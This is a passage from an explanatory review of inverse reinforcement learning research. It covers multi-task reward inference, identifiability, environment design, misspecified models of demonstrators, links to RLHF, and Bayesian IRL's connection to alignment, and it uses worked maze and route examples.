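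Their alternative still assumes a population but doesn't compute a posterior. It uses maximum causal entropy to find one set of reward weights per task, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between those weights and the average over all the tasks. The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on that average. Without it, each task's weights are estimated separately, while a very large penalty makes them nearly identical across tasks.

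They tested it in a 9 × 9 grid whose contents included gold, silver and lava. One simulated agent liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both. They gave the program 1,000 demonstrations from two of the agents and only a few from the other. After two demonstrations from that agent, the program found a near-optimal policy in all five runs. A single-task method needed at least 50, even in its best run. Pooling all the demonstrations worked for the agent that liked both metals, but never earned a positive total reward for either of the others.

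This method still needed a finite set of states and a known environment. Gleave and Habryka tried to go beyond these limits with neural networks, which they tested on a simulated car that had to reach the correct one of two flags. They succeeded only when the correct flag was always on the same side. When its side varied, even the single-task algorithm they were building on was still unreliable after 100 demonstrations.

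The objection about scale still applies. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat it for continuous environments, and avoid the problem by grouping demonstrations by how similar the behaviour looks before inferring any rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath kept to Bayesian inference and a grid of 100 squares. Their sampler infers how many types of agent there are and which demonstrations belong to which type. It separated two types perfectly. With three, it scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because some of the types behaved too much alike, which faster computers wouldn't fix.

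Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) offer the best solution so far to the problem of speed, in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that every agent's policy is a different mixture of a few shared patterns, so the slow calculations are needed only once per pattern. Going from 8 agents to 128 less than doubled the computing time. The method also estimated an agent's rewards better than separate analyses did for states that only other agents had visited. Like Gleave and Habryka's method, it gives a single estimate for each agent, without the probabilities that were the point of the Bayesian approach. All the environments were simulated.

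In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) similarly judge rewards by how near-optimal they make the demonstrators. They keep every reward function under which each demonstrator loses at most a stated amount. The 2011 model has a prior on ε, whereas they require an upper limit for each demonstrator and assume that all the demonstrators share one true reward function. Constant reward functions always pass this test, so from the functions they keep, they choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy. In a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, they measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned rewards. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum entropy method it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

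### Different preferences and joint decisions

In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues applied the combination of shared structure and individual differences to human values in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people in a given setting agree on what values such as efficiency and sustainability mean, but give them different weights. Their program learns the shared meanings from comparisons between courses of action, and then each agent's weights from its behaviour. They simulated firefighters weighing professional caution against saving lives no matter what, and drivers choosing routes through part of Shanghai.

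They treat combining different people's values as a separate problem, and a version of their example shows why. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, and takes the motorway. A second traveller, who gives efficiency four times the weight of sustainability, gets −9.2 and −9.6, and prefers the city.

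If the two share a car, their weights alone don't determine which way they should go. The city has the higher combined total, −14.8 against −15.0 for the motorway. But tripling all of the first traveller's weights wouldn't change any of his choices, and the motorway would then have the higher total, −25.8 against −26.0. Requiring each person's weights to add up to one, much as the Dirichlet prior does with rewards, would fix the scale and send them through the city. That requirement is a decision about how much each traveller should count, and nothing in their behaviour supports it over another.

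## Later tests and extensions, and the bearing on AI alignment, 2013 to 2026

In work first presented in 2013, Tossou and Dimitrakakis adapted both 2011 models to environments where the observer doesn't know what the actions do. Their comparisons were also a harder test of the original sampler than any before.

### Unknown environments

Tossou and Dimitrakakis computed Q-values from rewards without using transition probabilities. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features and used least-squares temporal differences, a standard technique, to estimate from the recorded transitions how much of each feature the demonstrator goes on to collect after each action. The Q-values are then a linear function of the reward weights, so the computer never has to solve a planning problem. These are the values of continuing to act as the demonstrator does, which are close to the optimal Q-values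 if the demonstrator is good.

They simplified the policy-optimality model further by putting the prior on value functions instead of rewards. One set of weights then determines both the Q-values and the softmax policy. With flat priors, the method amounts to multinomial logistic regression. It predicts the demonstrator's actions from the features and treats the fitted scores as Q-values.

Both methods return only the most probable set of weights, not the full posterior. An optimiser can find these weights quickly because, with flat priors, the problem has no false peaks. The inverse temperature c becomes a free parameter that can take any positive value. The user gets a policy, but no indication of how uncertain the inferred preferences are.

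The original sampler did badly despite the advantage of a known environment. In blackjack, with 201 states and an optimal player as demonstrator, it seems to have improved with more data, but its policy was still not close to the demonstrator's after 10,000 demonstrations. On a 32 × 32 grid, it stopped improving as the demonstrations accumulated. Tossou and Dimitrakakis's adaptation of the reward-prior model did best in blackjack. In noughts and crosses, both new methods learned to beat a random opponent more often than their demonstrator did, and never lost to a perfect one. Tossou and Dimitrakakis attributed the new methods' success partly to the easier optimisation problem, which suggests that the sampler did badly because of difficulty in finding good reward functions, not because of the model itself.

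### What one environment can reveal

The data would remain ambiguous even with a better search. Suppose an observer watches the softmax mouse in the three-square maze for long enough to learn its action probabilities exactly. The observer then has three numbers, one for each square, but a reward function that depends on both the square and the action has six. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, that choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the Q-values in each state.

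Imagine a second mouse that has no interest in food but dislikes stepping left. A step left costs it 0.81 in A, 1.71 in B and 0.9 in C. These are exactly the amounts that the first mouse, which likes the food in C, gives up by making the same steps. The two mice therefore behave identically. In general, for any function h of the state, the reward function

ρ′(s, a) = ρ(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

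where s′ is the next state, produces the same behaviour as ρ. (For the second mouse, h is the optimal value of each square.) An observer who assumes that only squares carry rewards can dismiss the second mouse, but nothing in the data supports that assumption.

The experimenter can separate them by opening a one-way passage from the left side of A into C. The first mouse will then usually step left from A, because this now leads straight to the food, while the second will still tend to step right. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify an agent's rewards up to a constant if their transitions differ sufficiently. In the same year, Kuno Kim and colleagues derived conditions under which a single environment is enough when the agent follows a maximum entropy policy. One condition is that the lengths of the loops through the environment's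 states have no common factor.

Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state instead. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the researchers set the value of quitting to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong value can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when their circumstances change.

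### Letting the learner choose the environment

The first 2011 paper left active elicitation, in which the observer influences what the agent reveals, for future work. Dimitrakakis took it up a decade later in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), which studies a learner and a human who share a goal that only the human knows. In the paper's example, the human is trying to reach a target in a maze, and the learner can unlock doors but doesn't know where the target is. The learner commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the human sees it and responds. The learner's choice of which doors to unlock therefore determines the maze in which the human gives the next demonstration.

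If the human responds optimally, each new maze can rule out more reward functions, because the true one must make every response optimal. For a human who makes mistakes, they used a Bayesian method with the softmax model. In their experiments, the learner estimated the rewards much better than standard IRL did from a fixed environment. They contrasted their setting with cooperative IRL, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In cooperative IRL, a human and a robot take turns demonstrating and performing a task.

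The next step was a rule for choosing the environment. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to pick the environment T that achieves

max_T min_π E[V\*(ρ, T) − V^π(ρ, T)],

where the expectation is over the current posterior on ρ. For each candidate environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected loss, given what it knows about the rewards. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even that policy has the highest expected loss.

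Suppose the food is equally likely to be in A or C, and the mouse starts in B. In the open maze, the optimal policy is worth 9 wherever the food is. A learner that has to commit to one side gets 9 half the time and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of 4.5. If a wall cuts off A, going right is the best policy wherever the food is, so the expected loss is zero. It is also zero if walls enclose B on both sides, because all policies then do equally well. The rule picks the open maze, which has the largest expected loss of the three and where the mouse's first few steps will show which side it prefers.

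Their own maze had three goals, each worth 1, and strips of lava worth −1. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found out about the other two. With the rule, the learner moved obstacles after each round to create a maze where its current estimate would do badly, so the expert had to reveal something new. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, the learner had located all the goals and most of the lava. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals, and in some of them the expert could not reach any goal.

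For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior with a set of separate estimates from a neural-network method. Each learner received 50 demonstrations. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards in ten environments for which there were no expert demonstrations. In the results below, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the expert's. The last column gives the scores of a program that copied the expert's actions.

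| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Demonstrations in several environments helped with all three simulated robots. Choosing the environments by the rule instead of at random helped in the maze and with the swimmer, but the differences in the other two tasks were within the margin of error. Inferring rewards is not always worthwhile, since copying did far better with the swimmer than any of the reward-learning methods.

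### Goals and errors

Observing an agent in new environments can distinguish one possible goal from another, but it can't show whether the agent's choices reflect its goals or its mistakes. In the two-action example, the choices determined only the product of c and the difference between the rewards, so two negative values would have fitted as well as two positive ones. The agent might prefer the action it rarely takes but have a negative c, which makes it tend to choose what it likes less. The Gamma prior rules this out by assuming that c is never negative, which is sensible for people and animals.

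In problems with several steps, the reversal needs one more change. If we reverse only the signs of ρ and c for the mouse in B, it steps right 71% of the time, compared with 85% for the original mouse. This is because optimal Q-values are calculated as if the mouse will make the best choices later. If the reversed mouse instead expects to make the worst possible choices later, its behaviour matches the original's exactly in any maze.

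Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the argument general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They showed that any behaviour is compatible with many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them, and that the simplest combination is often not the true one. One very simple explanation is that an agent wants to do exactly what it does, and does it perfectly. A true account of a person would be more complicated, because it would also have to describe their biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the result by saying that a learner that favours the simplest combination will always face degenerate solutions of this kind. The learner needs some assumption about how people make mistakes, which it can't get from behaviour alone.

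In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) began to work out how accurate that assumption has to be, and their 2024 paper gives the fullest answer. With unlimited data, an observer who uses the softmax model with the wrong positive value of c will still rank all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the rewards. This is reassuring about the first 2011 paper, whose prior on c fitted its demonstrators badly. But if the observer assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, the inference has no such tolerance for any kind of error.

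The softmax model is also not robust to even small mistakes about the discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measured errors on a scale from 0, for reward functions that rank policies identically, to 1, for those that rank them in the opposite order. They could not guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake about the discount factor.

The maze example shows why. Suppose a mouse with γ = 0.9 gets a bonus of 900 for entering a certain square and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. When the mouse enters, the penalty is discounted to 900, so the two cancel and don't affect its behaviour. An observer who assumes that γ = 0.91 discounts the penalty to only 910, and would expect the mouse to avoid the square. But the mouse behaves just like one with no bonus or penalty, so the observer must infer the same rewards for both. The two mice's true rewards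 are very different when judged with γ = 0.91, so the inference must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

These are worst cases, and a Bayesian observer has some protection. A prior that keeps rewards between 0 and 1, like the one in the first paper, rules out a bonus of 900. Skalse and Abate leave a fuller probabilistic analysis to future work. Real people may also not have a fixed discount factor. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, fits people's preferences better. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards and better models reduced them.

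Two papers from 2026 study imperfect demonstrators. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective and makes the same mistake in every environment. Rewards learned from this expert work about as well in a new environment as the expert would. The result doesn't cover large mistakes, such as the mouse's false memory of where the food is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers demonstrators who are still learning, whereas the earlier work on human error that it discusses assumes a person's policy stays fixed. The second 2011 paper used a learning demonstrator in its chain experiments, but its model also assumed a fixed policy.

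Rothkopf's later research on human movement partly addresses the problem of separating goals from errors. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (2022), Dominik Straub and Rothkopf analysed experiments in which people tracked a moving target on a screen. Someone who lags behind the target may not see it clearly, or may not think keeping up is worth the effort. Their model jointly estimates uncertainty in perception, imprecision in movement, the cost of effort and people's possibly mistaken beliefs about how the target moves. Earlier analyses ignored the movement and made people's perception look worse than it did in conventional tests, a problem the new model corrected. Conventional tests measure perception separately, so they provide evidence about errors that doesn't come from the tracking itself. The model still has to assume that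 people act optimally within their limits.

### Choosing between two answers

Developers of language models often learn what people want from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to score well on it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes IRL and RLHF as two ways to learn desired behaviour from human input, and suggests that IRL could help researchers interpret the reward models that RLHF produces.

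The two also share a formula. With only two options, a and b, the softmax rule becomes

P(a) = exp(c Q(a)) / [exp(c Q(a)) + exp(c Q(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−c [Q(a) − Q(b)])).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is common in RLHF. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing one of two options is its strength divided by the sum of both. Here the strengths are exp(c Q(a)) and exp(c Q(b)). In RLHF, the score of a complete answer replaces the Q-value, and c is usually 1. If people prefer one answer to another 85% of the time, its score under the model is about 1.7 higher, the same as the difference between the mouse's two Q-values in B.

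Some of the ambiguity also carries over, because the choices still determine only the product of c and the difference in scores. Fitting a single reward model to raters with different preferences raises the problem of mixed demonstrators that the second 2011 paper addressed. But raters judge finished answers, so inferring their preferences doesn't require working out how an action affects later choices, which is the hard part of IRL.

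The shared formula is much older than both the 2011 papers and RLHF, so it is not evidence that those papers influenced RLHF. Kleine Büning and colleagues trace its use in economics to Duncan Luce's 1959 work, and Rawat and Rust trace their field's version to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work.

### Bayesian IRL in 2026

Neither 2011 paper mentions AI alignment, but later researchers have connected alignment with Bayesian IRL in general. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from three principles that Stuart Russell proposed in 2019. An AI system's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should initially be uncertain what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that Bayesian IRL puts these principles into practice, with the prior expressing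 the initial uncertainty and demonstrations reducing it.

Their own method avoids the repeated planning that made the 2011 sampler slow. They infer a distribution over optimal Q-values and work backwards to the rewards:

ρ(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q\*(s′, b)].

For the mouse, stepping right from B has a Q-value of 9 and leads to C, where the best action has a Q-value of 10. The reward in B must therefore be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. To save more time, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it.

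On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five short demonstrations per grid, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, compared with 52.1% for an earlier fast method. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the optimal one, the new method's policies scored 70.8, compared with 75.4 for a slow but more exact sampler. The new method was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn Atari games directly from screen pixels. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while a leading imitation method without a posterior scored 20.0 and 740.

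The posterior was most useful for choosing which demonstrations to request. In a simulated lunar landing task, the learner did substantially better when it used its uncertainty to choose where the next demonstration should start than when it chose at random. Using the uncertainty to act cautiously helped much less. On the grids, policies designed to do well in the worst tenth of cases raised the score in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the score under the true rewards from 70.8 to 66.9.

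The accuracy of the intervals also depends on the model of the demonstrator. The simulated experts on the grids followed the softmax rule that the method assumes, so the 90.1% doesn't measure how often the intervals would contain a real person's preferences.
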